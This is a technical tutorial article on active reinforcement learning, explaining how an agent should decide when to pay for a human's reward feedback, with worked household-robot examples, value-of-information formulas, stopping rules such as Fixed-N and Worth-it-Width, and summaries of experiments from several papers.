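# Late rewards and the changing cost of asking a human in reinforcement learning

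## How a person supplies rewards, and what the usual model leaves out

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. Nobody tells it the right action. Instead, it receives a number, called the reward, after it acts, and over time it shifts towards behaviour that collects more reward. In a video game the reward can be the score, which a computer can read thousands of times a second at no cost. Many useful tasks have no score, so a person has to look at what the program did and judge it. That person may be asleep or busy with other work, and may answer only after the program has moved on to something else.

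Suppose a household robot folds laundry and tidies the kitchen, and its owner judges the work. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes such a robot, from the company Physical Intelligence, that folds laundry in real homes and makes espresso on a professional machine. It learned partly from a single verdict of success or failure on each attempt.

### The basic concepts

The learning program is the *agent*. The owner, who judges its behaviour and supplies the rewards, is the *supervisor*. At each time step, the agent is in some *state* (where the shirt lies, how the arms are bent, what is on the counter) and takes an *action*, such as closing a gripper on a sleeve. The world then moves to a new state. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action for each state, and learning means changing the policy.

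A good policy looks beyond the next reward. Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the *return* from step $t$ onwards as

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the further off they are. Murphy gives some figures. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that lies fifteen steps away counts for 0.86, and one that lies seventeen steps away counts for 0.84, so the agent has a slight reason to finish sooner. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and steps of a tenth of a second, the agent in effect plans about two seconds ahead, which is hopeless for folding a shirt. Where the task has a known number of steps, its *horizon*, the designer can set $\gamma$ to 1 and simply add the rewards up.

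The standard mathematical model of this is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each state and action, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. Each time the robot acts, it receives the reward along with the new state, at no cost. The model therefore can't represent an owner who is temporarily unavailable to give a reward.

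A *multi-armed bandit* is the special case with a single state, named after a row of slot machines with different payouts. Suppose the robot can fold a towel in half or in thirds, and nothing about one towel affects the next. The owner scores each fold between 0 and 1, and on average gives thirds 0.7 and halves 0.5. The robot has to try both methods to learn these averages, and each towel it folds in half earns 0.2 less on average than one folded in thirds. Its *regret* is the total reward it loses compared with folding every towel in thirds. If regret grows more slowly than the number of towels, the robot's average reward per towel approaches that of the best choice.

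### Why a person, and why the person's time matters

In the lecture slides *Human Preferences and Human Control for Reinforcement Learners*, Owain Evans, who worked on several early papers on this problem, lists three ways of telling an agent what to do: writing the reward function by hand before learning starts, learning from human demonstrations, and having a human provide rewards while the agent runs. Writing a reward function by hand for "the kitchen looks tidy" is hard because a household robot's owner recognises tidiness using concepts the robot does not yet have. Judging tidiness is easier, and the owner need only judge what the robot actually did, which is a tiny fraction of what it could have done.

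Supplying rewards is still work for a person. In *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* (2026), a study of robot arms that learn to insert pegs and assemble pipes, a human operator ended each successful attempt, gave the reward, and put the parts back for the next try, in training sessions of up to two and a half hours. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which concerns robots that work alongside people, points out that good-or-bad ratings are quick to give but carry little information, so the robot needs more of them.

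A common way to ask the supervisor less often is to train a *reward model*, which predicts the reward the supervisor would give. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) describes a typical example, an earlier system called GUIDE. A person watches the agent and scores it in real time. GUIDE trains the agent directly on these scores and also stores each one with the stretch of behaviour it refers to. It uses the stored data to fit a model that predicts the score from the behaviour, and the model's predictions replace the person's scores once the person leaves. Somebody still has to supply the first scores, though, and a model trained on towels may not work for wine glasses, so the robot still needs a way to decide which judgements to ask for.

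### Paying to see the reward

David Krueger, Jan Leike, Owain Evans and John Salvatier gave that decision a precise form in a paper for a workshop at the 2016 NeurIPS conference, which they put online four years later. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, start from the ordinary model and change one thing: the agent does not see its reward unless it pays. At each step it chooses an action and also whether to send a *query*, a request to be told the reward for that action. A query costs a fixed amount $c > 0$, the *query cost*, in the same units as reward. The agent knows $c$ in advance. It must decide whether to ask before it sees the next state, and its aim is to maximise

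$$\sum_t \left( r_t - c\,q_t \right)$$

where $q_t$ is 1 if the agent asks at step $t$ and 0 if it does not. (With a discount factor, both the rewards and the costs shrink with time.)

The sum includes all the rewards, even the ones the agent never sees. If the robot folds a towel badly while the owner is out and does not ask about it, the sum still goes down. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) stresses that an agent that does something bad without asking is not "knowingly punished", but the loss still counts. An unseen reward is therefore different from a reward of zero. In the paper's model, when the agent does not ask, it records a blank and leaves its beliefs about the rewards unchanged. If it recorded zeros, it would learn that unobserved work is worthless or, where the true rewards are negative, that going unobserved is an improvement.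 The monitored Markov decision process, a later model in which a separate process controls whether the agent sees its reward, treats unseen rewards the same way.

For bandits, Krueger and colleagues write the expected regret over $n$ rounds as

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n} \left(\mu^* - R_t + c\,Q_t\right)\right]$$

Here $\mu^*$ is the average reward of the best arm, $R_t$ is the reward the agent actually earned, and $Q_t$ indicates whether it asked. Suppose the robot has 100 towels to fold and each query adds 0.5 to its loss. If it never asks, it has no grounds for preferring either method. If it picks one at random and sticks to it, it loses nothing half the time and 20 the other half, so it loses 10 on average. Now suppose it folds five towels each way and asks about all ten, and the answers are enough to identify the better method. It loses 1 on the five inferior folds and 5 on the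 queries, for a total of 6. Asking is better here, even though each query adds more than twice as much loss as a bad fold, because the robot can then use the better method on the remaining 90 towels.

The same trade-off appears outside robotics. Schulze and Evans use the example of a medical trial in which the treatments are cheap but a doctor's evaluation costs £5,000 per patient. After 200 patients, the two treatments look almost equally good. An ordinary bandit algorithm doesn't account for the £5,000, so it can't determine when another evaluation is no longer worth the money. An agent should rely on its existing estimates when the query cost is enormous, and it can ask every time when the cost is negligible. Nearly all the algorithms and results for cases between these extremes assume a constant cost.

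### What the definition assumes

Krueger and colleagues state two simplifying assumptions. The agent sees a reward as soon as it asks for it, and it can ask only about its current action.

The argument for the second assumption is that the supervisor may notice things the agent cannot. The owner sees a stain on the shirt that the robot's cameras miss, and can take it into account while the shirt is on the table. If the robot asked next week about "a shirt like this one", the owner's answer would not account for the stain. If the robot's own record of the situation contained everything important, it could just as well ask about past actions, or about ones it had only imagined. The second assumption also depends on the first, because a late answer is about a past action. Dropping the first assumption therefore means revising the second.

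Krueger and colleagues devote four sentences to the difficulties of having a person give rewards instantly. They write that for many problems, keeping a person "on-call" to do this is itself costly. They suggest that a query cost that depends on the situation, for example one "determined online by a human", could deal with this. They also note that instant rewards are impossible when the agent acts on much shorter time-scales than the human, and suggest that further work could study the effects of late rewards.

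A question from a robot has a higher cost to its owner at two in the morning than at breakfast. Staying within earshot all Saturday in case the robot asks something restricts the owner's day even if no question comes. And a robot that changes its grip many times a second cannot wait for an opinion on every grip. Krueger and colleagues raised these problems but did not solve them, saying that relaxing the assumptions would be valuable but was "beyond the scope" of the paper. The paper gives no rule for how a person might set the cost, no cost for standing by, and no algorithm for late answers. Its experiments use fixed costs, 2 and 50 in the bandits and 1 and 10 in the larger problems, and every answer arrives immediately.

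### Late news and late events

In reinforcement learning, the old phrase "delayed reward" usually refers to a delay that comes from the environment rather than from a slow supervisor. *Introduction* (1992), a short article in *Machine Learning*, names delayed reward and trial-and-error search as the field's two distinguishing features. The delay it describes arises because an action can change the next situation and, through it, all later rewards.

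If the robot leaves the freezer door ajar at noon and the food has thawed by six, the thawed food is a *delayed consequence*. The bad result happens at six, so even an owner who stood in the kitchen all day could not have thrown the food out earlier. If the robot folds a shirt badly at noon and the owner comes home at six, sees it and gives a low score, the wait for the score is a *reward delay*, because the shirt was already badly folded at noon. In both cases the robot receives a low score at six for something it did at noon, but a quicker supervisor would remove only the reward delay.

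The discount factor should shrink the loss of the food, which occurs six hours after the action, but not the loss on the shirt, which occurs at noon no matter when the owner reports it. A robot that records the shirt's score at six wrongly discounts an immediate loss and attributes it to whatever it was doing at six.

Pierre Liotet's thesis *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes nearly the same distinction. Liotet's example of the first kind is chess, where the result is easy to score but individual moves are not, so the designer puts the whole reward on the last move. He calls the second kind *reward collection delay*: each step has a well-defined reward, but the agent collects it some steps later. He adds that one can treat the first as an instance of the second, with every reward held back until the end of the game. The distinction therefore depends partly on how somebody chose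 to define the reward, and a supervisor who gives one verdict per load of laundry doesn't fit neatly into either kind. All these cases involve *credit assignment*, which means working out which earlier action a piece of feedback refers to. *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (2026) uses the term for games in which the only reward is a win or a loss at the end. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) gives the plainest definition of a reward delay, which is that the system withholds the reward for $n$ steps.

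### Three different times

Whether an answer is late depends on what it is late for, and three lengths of time matter.

The agent's step is the shortest interval. The arms in the system of Amin and colleagues take a new position command every 20 milliseconds. According to *SmoothRL* (2026), large robot models typically need tens to hundreds of milliseconds to compute a batch of actions, so current systems compute the next batch while the robot is still carrying out the last one. Even hundreds of milliseconds is much less time than a person needs to look at a shirt and judge it.

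The supervisor's response time, from the moment the agent asks to the moment it has the answer, also varies. An owner at the kitchen table might answer in two seconds, during which the robot's arms receive a hundred commands, while an owner at work might not answer until evening. Amin and colleagues ask for one judgement per attempt rather than one per movement. Their robot has 200 seconds to fold a T-shirt, so a single judgement can cover as many as 10,000 commands.

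The last delay is the time until the policy changes, because an answer does not affect the robot's behaviour until then. Amin and colleagues collect a round of attempts, retrain on everything gathered so far, and only then give the robot its new policy. *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* instead updates the policy while the robot works. Its longest sessions involved up to 80,000 robot actions and 170,000 small adjustments by the learning program, about two per action.

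The same reply can therefore be late by one of these measures and early by another. If the household robot retrains overnight, a score given at six in the evening is as useful as one given at noon, provided the robot has recorded which shirt the score was for. If the robot adjusts its policy every few seconds, waiting until six for the score means it repeats the same mistake all afternoon as it folds the rest of the basket.

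## When an answer is worth a fixed price

In the easiest case, every query has the same cost, the robot knows that cost, and the owner answers at once. The robot still has to weigh the immediate cost of asking against a benefit spread over many later folds, and most standard exploration methods get this comparison wrong.

### What an answer is worth

The *value of information* (VOI) is the expected gain in future reward from learning an answer before choosing further actions. If $y$ is the answer, $G$ the total reward still to come and $\pi$ the policy the agent follows from now on, then

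$$\text{VOI} = \mathbb{E}_y\left[\max_\pi \mathbb{E}[G \mid y, \pi]\right] - \max_\pi \mathbb{E}[G \mid \pi]$$

In the first term the agent picks its policy after seeing the answer, and in the second it picks without seeing it. According to Krueger and colleagues, an optimal agent asks when the difference between the two terms exceeds the query cost $c$.

Suppose the robot knows that folding a towel in half earns 0.5. Folding it in thirds earns either 0.7 or 0.3, with equal probability, and one answer would reveal which. Forty towels will remain after that answer. Without it, both methods have an expected reward of 0.5 per towel, so the robot expects 20 in total. With it, the robot earns 28 if thirds turns out to be better and 20 if not, an average of 24 before the query cost. The answer is therefore worth 4. If only ten towels remained, it would be worth 1. At a query cost of 2, the robot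 should ask when 40 towels remain but not when only ten do.

A robot can be uncertain about a reward and still gain nothing from an answer. If folding in thirds earned either 0.6 or 0.8, for example, the robot would fold in thirds whatever the owner said.

Real scores are noisier than this, because an owner may pass one good fold and fail the next. When each score is simply pass or fail, dynamic programming can find the optimal query policy by working through every possible combination of passes and failures. Krueger and colleagues report that the number of combinations grows like $n^{2K}$ for $n$ rounds and $K$ arms. Two ways of folding over 100 towels already give roughly 100 million combinations, and six arms over 10,000 rounds give about $10^{48}$, so practical methods have to approximate.

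### Why standard exploration never asks

In an ordinary bandit, trying an arm always reveals its reward, so a method only has to make the agent try uncertain arms often enough. *Optimism* assumes each uncertain reward is as high as the evidence allows. *Thompson sampling* draws one possible set of rewards at random from the agent's beliefs and acts as if it were true. When seeing a reward requires a query with a fixed price, neither method gives the agent a reason to query. Schulze and Evans explain that both methods plan as though the rewards were known, and an agent that knows the rewards gains nothing by asking for them.

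Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of each action from experience, fails more directly. It treats "fold in thirds and ask" and "fold in thirds without asking" as two actions. Both make the same fold, but asking adds a cost of $c$, so the agent learns to avoid asking, even if the answer would improve the next thousand folds.

Krueger and colleagues point out that a robot stops asking too early if it compares the cost only with the value of the next answer. Suppose the robot has five scores for each method, averaging 0.7 for thirds and 0.5 for halves, and always uses the method with the higher average. A perfect score for the next fold in halves would raise the average for halves to 0.58, and a zero for the next fold in thirds would lower the average for thirds to 0.58. Neither would change the robot's choice, so the next answer has zero value and the robot stops asking, however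 small the cost. Yet five perfect scores in a row for halves would raise their average to 0.75 and reverse the choice, so a run of answers can have value that a one-step estimate misses.

One-step estimates can work when a single answer is decisive. One reply about what somebody wants for breakfast can change the whole plan, whereas one score for one towel rarely does. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model assistant that decides whether to ask users what they meant. It simulates the replies a user might give, estimates how much better it could act after each one, and asks only if the estimated improvement exceeds the cost of the question. On a benchmark of household tasks, with another language model playing the user, it satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences, against 44% for a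 model fine-tuned to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions.

### An agent that stops asking never resumes

The bandit problem is much simpler when the price of asking is constant. If the robot decides not to ask about the current towel, it reaches the next one with the same scores and one fewer towel on which to use an answer. If an answer wasn't worth the price before, it isn't worth it now. Krueger and colleagues conclude that the optimal strategy is to ask for some number of rounds and then stop for good, so the robot only has to choose when to stop.

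Efroni, Merlis and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-Budget Matching for Sequential Budgeted Learning*, proved a related result for bandit agents with a fixed budget of $B$ queries instead of a price. For any strategy, another strategy has the same expected regret and uses all $B$ queries in the first $B$ rounds, so saving queries for later doesn't reduce expected regret.

Both arguments hold only if the rounds are alike. If queries became cheaper in the evening, or an unfamiliar kind of laundry arrived, the robot might have good reason to start asking again.

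### How many times to ask

Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues (2023), in *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations*, derive a stopping point that needs very little information. Take an ordinary bandit algorithm whose regret, before query costs, is at most $K\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ observed rounds. ($K$ is now a constant that measures how slowly the algorithm learns.) Its average regret per round is then at most $K/\sqrt{n}$. Assume the average gets no worse once the answers stop. If the agent asks in the first $n$ of $T$ rounds, its total loss is at most

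$$cn + K\sqrt{n} + (T-n)\frac{K}{\sqrt{n}} = cn + \frac{TK}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The first term on the right is what the agent pays for answers, and the second is what it loses through bad choices. More queries raise the first and lower the second. Setting the derivative with respect to $n$ to zero gives

$$c - \frac{TK}{2n^{3/2}} = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \left(\frac{TK}{2c}\right)^{2/3}$$

Tucker and colleagues call this the *Fixed-N* rule. With $T = 10{,}000$ and $K = 1$, it gives the following:

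| Query cost | Queries | Spent on queries | Bound on loss from bad choices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 184 | 368 | 737 | 1,105 |
| 50 | 22 | 1,100 | 2,132 | 3,232 |

A price 25 times higher cuts the number of queries by a factor of about 8.5 and roughly triples the total loss. At either price, the agent spends roughly half as much on answers as it may lose through bad choices.

$K = 1$ keeps the arithmetic simple but is far too small for the guarantees that Tucker and colleagues rely on. Their experiments use $K = 8\sqrt{k\log(Tk/\delta)}$ for $k$ arms, where $\delta$ is the probability of failure the designer will accept. For two arms, 10,000 rounds and $\delta = 0.05$, $K$ is about 40, and the agent then asks more than 2,000 times at a cost of 2. The number of questions is the same when one arm is plainly better as when the two are almost identical.

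### Why paying for answers raises the loss

Substituting the best $n$ into the bound gives a total loss proportional to $c^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. Tucker and colleagues prove that no algorithm's worst-case loss can grow more slowly than this. In an ordinary bandit, the corresponding rate is $T^{1/2}$.

The difference comes from arms that are hard to tell apart. If two arms differ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in average reward, it takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ scores to tell which is better. In an ordinary bandit, each of those trials loses at most $\varepsilon$, so the agent loses about $1/\varepsilon$ in total while finding the better arm. An agent that never finds it can lose $\varepsilon$ in every round, or $T\varepsilon$ over $T$ rounds. The hardest case for the agent is the gap at which these two losses are equal, $\varepsilon = 1/\sqrt{T}$, where the loss is about $\sqrt{T}$.

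Suppose each score costs $c$, however close the arms are. Finding out which arm is better then costs about $c/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the gap between their average rewards. The loss is largest when this cost equals $T\varepsilon$, the loss from playing the worse arm for all $T$ rounds. That happens at $\varepsilon = (c/T)^{1/3}$, where the loss is about $c^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. With $T = 10{,}000$ and $c = 2$, the gap is about 0.06 and the loss, constants aside, is about 585, compared with 100 in the ordinary bandit. To halve its average loss per round, an algorithm that pays for scores needs eight times as many rounds, compared with four times as many for an ordinary bandit algorithm.

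The formal proof uses several coins, one of them biased by an amount proportional to $(c/T)^{1/3}$. An algorithm can't reliably find the biased coin if it buys few flips, but buying many costs as much as the algorithm would have lost without them.

Parts of this result are older. Krueger and colleagues had already taken the $T^{2/3}$ factor from the theory of partial monitoring, which studies decisions with incomplete feedback. *Prediction with Limited Advice and Multiarmed Bandits with Paid Observations* (2014) had given a bound of order $(cN\ln N)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, plus a smaller term, for a different game with $N$ arms. In that game, an adversary may set the rewards, and the player may pay to see the reward of any arm, including arms it did not play.

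These rates all describe the worst case. Baudry, Boyer and Rebeschini (2025), in *Linear contextual bandits with paid observations*, show that regret, including query costs, can grow only logarithmically in $T$ when rewards come from fixed distributions and one arm is clearly best in every situation. Their algorithm keeps the $T^{2/3}$ guarantee if an adversary chooses the rewards. *A Simple and Adaptive Learning Rate for FTRL in Online Learning* (2024) gave the first guarantees covering both cases for bandits with paid observations, in the simpler setting where the situation is the same in every round. A robot whose two folding methods differ widely should therefore have much lower regret than $c^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, provided its stopping rule responds to what it has seen.

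### Stopping when the difference is too small to matter

Tucker and colleagues' *Worth-it-Width* rule does respond. Take one arm with a known reward and another with an unknown average, a distance $\Delta$ apart. Standard confidence bounds imply that at most $8\log(2T/\delta)/\Delta^2$ answers will show which is better. Buying them costs up to $8c\log(2T/\delta)/\Delta^2$, while committing to the wrong arm costs $T\Delta$. The two are equal at

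$$\Delta = \left(\frac{8c\log(2T/\delta)}{T}\right)^{1/3}$$

If the gap is smaller than this, a wrong choice costs less than a thorough investigation.

With $k$ unknown arms, the logarithm becomes $\log(2kT/\delta)$, and the resulting threshold is the width $w$. The agent keeps an upper and a lower confidence bound for each arm. It takes the arm with the highest lower bound as its fallback and measures how far each other arm's upper bound rises above that value. It commits to the fallback once the largest such distance is at most $w$, or if the fallback is clearly best. Otherwise it asks about either the fallback or the arm with the largest distance, whichever it has fewer scores for. With two arms, 10,000 rounds, $\delta = 0.05$ and a query cost of 2, $w$ is about 0.28, so the robot stops as soon as it is confident that it is giving up no more than 0.28 per towel. The actual loss is usually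 much smaller.

Krueger and colleagues had earlier proposed a quicker test, the *mind-changing cost heuristic*. It estimates the number of queries in a row, $\hat{m}$, that would bring the second-best arm's average level with the best arm's, and asks only if

$$c\,\hat{m} < \alpha \times (\text{expected loss from committing now})$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant the designer sets. This avoids the mistake of the one-step estimate. In the example with five scores for each method and averages of 0.7 and 0.5, their formula gives $\hat{m} = 3$. At a query cost of 0.5 and with $\alpha = 1$, the robot keeps asking as long as it expects to lose more than 1.5 by committing. In bandits with 10,000 rounds the heuristic never quite beat the best competing method, but it coped better with different prices than competitors whose stopping points ignored the price.

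Tucker and colleagues compared the rules on two-armed bandits with a query cost of 1 and horizons of 1,000 to 100,000 rounds. The mind-changing heuristic stopped querying earlier and was much more likely to settle on the worse arm. This did little harm when the arms had similar average rewards or the horizon was short. With larger gaps and longer horizons, Worth-it-Width did better.

The tests also showed why an agent can't run an ordinary algorithm and stop asking once one arm is clearly ahead. The algorithm soon avoids the arm that looks worse, so the agent never collects enough scores to rule that arm out and keeps asking. It did about as badly as an agent that always asks.

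### When the rounds differ

Real laundry varies, and a robot that has stopped asking about towels may have good reason to ask about a silk blouse. Bandit researchers call such information about the current round a *context*. For this case Tucker and colleagues keep an upper bound $\Phi$ on the loss per round, given everything observed so far. With $T - t$ rounds left, the agent asks if

$$(T-t)\left[\Phi(\text{now}) - \Phi(\text{after this answer})\right] \geq c$$

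The left-hand side is the reduction in the worst-case future loss. An answer about a familiar item hardly changes $\Phi$, but one about an unfamiliar item may change it a great deal. In tests on records of which articles visitors to Yahoo's front page clicked, with query costs of 0.01 and 0.1, this rule earned as much over 1,000 rounds as a linear model trained on all the data without query costs. Fixed-N did poorly because it asked more often than necessary.

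Spending a query budget as fast as it comes in can fail badly when contexts vary. Efroni and colleagues describe an adversary that watches the budget. In a laundry room, it would hand the robot a towel whenever a query is available and a shirt whenever none is. The robot would learn nothing about shirts, and its regret would grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Their remedy is to ask only when the confidence interval for an action is wider than one over the square root of the remaining budget. Such an adversary is unlikely in a laundry room, but an owner who is free only when the easy work arrives would have the same effect.

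### Tasks with many steps

In a bandit, every reward can help the agent choose an action, but a task with many steps can include rewards that don't affect which policy is best. A chess game always starts from the same position, so a reward attached to that position adds the same amount to every policy's return. Krueger and colleagues call such states unavoidable and point out that an agent should never ask about their rewards. If the robot has to walk to the laundry basket whatever it does next, the owner's opinion of the walk can't help it decide what to do, however uncertain it is about that opinion.

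They therefore set the number of queries separately for each state $s$ and action $a$:

$$N(s,a) = \frac{k \cdot E \cdot \text{VOI}[R(s,a)]}{c}$$

$E$ is the number of episodes (complete attempts at the task) still to come, $R(s,a)$ is the reward, and $k$ is a constant that sets how readily the agent asks. If knowing a reward would add 0.01 per episode, 4,096 episodes remain and $k = 1$, the agent asks about 41 times if each query costs 1 and about four times if each costs 10. Knowing the reward of an unavoidable state has zero value, so the agent never asks about it.

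The formula estimates a query's value by comparing two simulated agents. One version measures how much knowing the queried reward exactly would add to what the agent already believes. The other measures how much it would add if the agent already knew every other reward. Exact knowledge is worth more than the few noisy scores a person would give, so the formula tends to overstate the query's value.

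An alternative is to use the same $N$ for every state and action and choose it by simulation. The agent simulates itself with different values of $N$ in environments that fit its beliefs, and keeps the value that did best. An approximation that needs less computation repeats this at the start of every episode.

Krueger and colleagues tried these methods for 4,096 episodes at query costs of 1 and 10. One environment was a chain of ten states with a reward only at the end. Another, the long-Y, was a corridor of unavoidable states that split only at the last step, so only the two end states were worth asking about. The value-of-information methods did better in the long-Y, as intended. The simulation methods did better in the chain, where the value-of-information methods collected more reward but lost the gain to query costs. The value-of-information methods also asked too little in the early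 episodes, when answers would have been most useful.

At the higher cost, an agent that never asked did remarkably well in the chain. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the task and to the agent's initial beliefs, which overestimated the rewards. The price also matters, since asking 25 times about each of just ten states costs 2,500 at a price of 10, or about 0.6 per episode over 4,096 episodes. Krueger and colleagues say their results are too limited to rank the methods rigorously.

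### Planning the questions by simulation

Schulze and Evans took a more principled approach, treating the agent's beliefs about rewards as part of its state. A query is then an action that moves the agent to a state with better beliefs. If the agent follows an optimal plan for this enlarged problem, it asks exactly when an answer is worth its cost, with no separate rule for asking. The problem is far too big to solve exactly, so they use *Monte-Carlo tree search*, which estimates the value of a choice by simulating many possible futures after it and runs more simulations for promising choices.

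An existing algorithm of this kind, BAMCP, hardly ever asked. A query helps in a simulation only if the simulated agent later uses the answer, and BAMCP used a simple policy, trained on real experience, to choose the later actions in each simulation. Without real queries, that policy learned nothing and so made no use of simulated answers, which made asking seem useless. Schulze and Evans developed BAMCP++, in which the simple policy also learns from the answers within each simulation. BAMCP++ also averages several simulations before judging a choice, so that a few unlucky ones don't rule out asking.

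The first test was a bandit whose arms gave a reward 20% and 80% of the time, with a query cost of 0.5. With more than 15 rounds, BAMCP++ scored close to an agent that always plays the better arm and incurs the cost of three queries. BAMCP did little better than chance. At exactly 15 rounds, BAMCP++ wrongly rated not asking as better on the first move, even with 100,000 simulations. This happened because a query is worth its cost over so few rounds only if the agent then plays almost perfectly, and most simulated futures contain mistakes.

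They also compared BAMCP++ with the mind-changing heuristic and with First-N, which asks about each state-action pair the first $N$ times the agent visits it. The tasks included 25 randomly generated ones with five states and three actions, and two kinds of corridor. In a "late fork" the agent's only choice comes at the end, so it can't avoid the earlier states. An "early fork" puts the choice at the beginning, so every later reward is relevant to it. The maximum reward per episode in the fork tasks is 1, and the scores are averages after subtracting query costs.

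| Task | BAMCP++ | Mind-changing heuristic | First-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random tasks | 60.2 | 48.5 | 55.7 |
| Late fork, length 4, 30 episodes | 28.2 | 25.1 | 26.1 |
| Late fork, length 5, 50 episodes | 43.5 | 42.1 | 45.2 |
| Early fork, length 5, 50 episodes | 32.9 | 39.3 | 42.9 |

BAMCP++ did best on the random tasks and the shorter forks, where it chose its questions better. On the longest early fork, it came last by a wide margin because the same 200,000 simulations had to cover 250 future steps. That task has only ten states, far fewer than a household robot faces. First-N did surprisingly well, partly because all the rewards were about equally noisy, so a single $N$ tuned on the random tasks also worked well on the others.

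### Fixed prices and budgets in recent work

Recent methods for larger problems mostly use a signal that is easier to measure than the value of information. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika J H, 2025) uses the agent's progress. With its method, SPARQ, the agent asks for help when its performance drops by more than a set amount or has not improved for a set number of steps. The agent has a fixed query budget and a waiting period after each query. The paper tests SPARQ on a simulated robot arm learning to pick up a cube over 50,000 steps. A program stood in for the human, and its action replaced the agent's whenever the agent asked.

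SPARQ reached 100% success using 13.2% of the budget. Asking all the time also reached 100% but used 26.6%, and never asking reached 61%. Asking at random reached 100% with 12.6% of the budget. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H explain that the task is so simple that almost any timing of the queries helps. They report that return minus query costs, at 0.05 per query, was highest for asking all the time (198.4), followed by random asking (196.6) and SPARQ (192.4), so halving the number of queries lowered the net return. The progress signal also has a weakness in principle, because performance stops improving both when an agent is stuck and when it has mastered the task and no longer benefits from answers. SPARQ did keep asking occasionally after it had learned to pick up the cube.

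Language-model training has a similar problem with labels. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several solutions to, say, a maths problem, and a program rewards those that match the known answer. When nobody has supplied the answer, the program can use the model's most common answer instead. Wang, Lu and colleagues (*When Self-Belief Misleads*, 2026) found that models trained this way improve at first and then collapse, because rewarding a wrong majority answer makes the model more likely to repeat it. They therefore let the training program request correct answers for a limited share of the problems.

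Wang and colleagues measure how much a correct answer would change training. Each solution's reward, adjusted for the average and spread of its group, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that solution. They compute the adjusted rewards once using the majority answer and once using the correct one, then take the distance between the two lists. Suppose a model writes eight solutions and five agree. If those five are right, the distance is 0 and buying the answer is pointless. If all eight are wrong, it is about 2.8. If the other three are right, it is about 5.7, the largest possible value for eight solutions, because the majority vote pushes the model in exactly the wrong direction.

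Since nobody can compute the distance without already having the answer, their method, CARE, trains two small classifiers to predict it. One estimates whether the majority is right. The other estimates the distance for the doubtful problems. CARE trusts the most reliable majority votes, buys answers where the predicted distance is largest, and drops the remaining problems. The average scores on six maths benchmarks, in per cent, were:

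| Model size (parameters) | No correct answers | 20% bought at random | 20% bought by CARE | All correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 23.2 | 22.9 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| 4 billion | 32.0 | 32.2 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| 8 billion | 36.5 | 35.5 | 43.6 | 44.6 |

In two of the three cases, buying a fifth of the answers at random was no better than buying none. But part of CARE's advantage comes from discarding unreliable majority votes. When Wang and colleagues trained the random-purchase version only on the purchased answers, it did better than when they included the unreliable votes. On the smallest model, CARE matched full labelling with 40% of the answers.

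Choosing carefully which of a model's responses people compare also reduces the number of labels needed. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) chose which responses to send for annotation and matched or beat fixed selection methods with as little as a sixth of the annotated data. In *Which Rewards Matter?*, Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025) studied which states to label in recorded data from small sequential tasks when only some can be labeled. The most useful labels were along the best routes and at states from which an agent could return to those routes after a mistake. This may be partly due to their training method, which replaces each missing reward with zero or the lowest possible reward and so makes a good route without labels look worthless.

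A budget sets the total spending in advance. None of these three labelling studies examines whether the last label was worth its price, a judgment an agent has to make when each query has a fixed cost.

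## What it costs to keep a person on call

So far the query cost has covered each answer but not the person's availability. Suppose the household robot asks for a score for a shirt while its owner is upstairs writing a report. She stops writing, comes down, works out what the robot was trying to do, gives a score, then goes back up and looks for her place. Giving the score takes ten seconds, but she also has to stay at home that afternoon to be available.

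Some of these costs rise with every query, and others depend on how long the person is available or how often the robot calls her away:

| Cost | Owner with other work to do | Person hired to sit with the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Standing by | Per hour, if she has to stay nearby | Per hour |
| Being interrupted | Per interruption | None |
| Understanding the situation | Per interruption | Mostly once, at the start |
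| Giving the answer | Per query | Per query, within hours already paid for |
| Returning to other work | Per interruption | Once, at the end |

Suppose the hired person earns $30 an hour and the robot asks 12 questions an hour, so each answer costs $2.50. A ten-second answer uses only about 8 cents' worth of the person's time, and all twelve together take two minutes. The other $29 pays for the 58 minutes the person spends available between questions. A thirteenth question would add nothing to the bill and would lower the average to $2.31. The average would fall to about 8 cents only if the robot asked 360 questions an hour, with no pause between them.

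Neither $2.50 nor 8 cents works as the query cost for every decision. If each answer is worth $1, a robot charged $2.50 per query never asks, even though asking sixty such questions in an hour would return $60 for $30. A robot charged 8 cents asks too readily, because it would call somebody in for a single question worth 10 cents.

### Asking in sessions

Starting a session costs $F$, and each query within it costs $c$. A session with $m$ queries therefore costs $F + cm$, or $F/m + c$ per query. The robot should start a session if the answers it would get are worth more than $F + cm$ in total. Once the person is there, it should make the next query if the answer is worth more than $c$.

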